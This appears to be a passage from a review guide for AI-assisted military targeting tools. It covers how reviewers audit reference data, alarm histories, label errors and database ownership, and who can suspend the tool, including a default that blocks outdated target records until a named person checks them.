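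| Reference set | The data, with dates, regions and sensors | Nobody can say whether the tool was working when the data were collected |
| Alarm history | Each alarm, the decision, who made it and why | No alarms at all, or dozens dismissed together |
| Label audits | Second checks of a random sample by people who cannot see the first answer | Checks only of items that the tool flagged |
| Power to suspend | The written authority and the last time somebody used it | Only people who need the tool's results can stop it |

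Each database that feeds the tool needs an owner, and so does the model. The reviewer can test this by picking one entry and asking who would correct it if an analyst in another agency noticed an error. If the answer involves an email to a shared address, the reviewer should send one and see whether anyone acts on it. The model registry required by Directive 505 would be a natural place to record each owner's name.

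The evidence behind each database entry should match current conditions, just as a model's reference set should. The date of the last edit can be misleading, because someone may have corrected the spelling of a place name in 2025 while the classification still rested on an image from 2013. The reviewer should ask for the date of the newest image or report that supports the classification.

An empty alarm history is not reassuring. Suppose a team checks its detector once a day, with a threshold that 1% of normal days exceed. If the days are independent, the chance of a whole year without an alarm is

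0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6%

If there are no alarms, the monitoring has probably failed or somebody has raised the threshold. If there are alarms, the reviewer should pick several and follow each one from the first warning to the final decision. A reason such as "operational need" does not show that anybody looked at the data. The most useful entries are those where somebody overrode a warning and later learned whether that was right, because they show how often overriding is safe.

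A label audit needs to cover enough records to support the conclusions drawn from it. If a team compares 200 randomly chosen target records with recent evidence and finds ten wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about 3 points. Even if the team finds none wrong, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 wrong entries in a list of 1,000 targets. Each target therefore still needs to be checked before a strike, even when the audit finds no errors in its sample. The auditors should also draw a separate sample of the oldest records, where errors are probably more common.

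The person with the power to suspend the tool should be somebody whose success does not depend on how many targets it helps produce. A commander may still need to overrule that person in an emergency, but should have to do so by name, in writing and for a limited time. The reviewer can also test the response by inserting a test record with a ten-year-old image, or degrading a batch of test images, and timing how long somebody takes to stop the record or the model from being used. For fixed sites that pose no immediate threat, the safest default is for the software to block an outdated record until a named person has checked it, so that the strike does not go ahead if nobody has time to respond to the warning.
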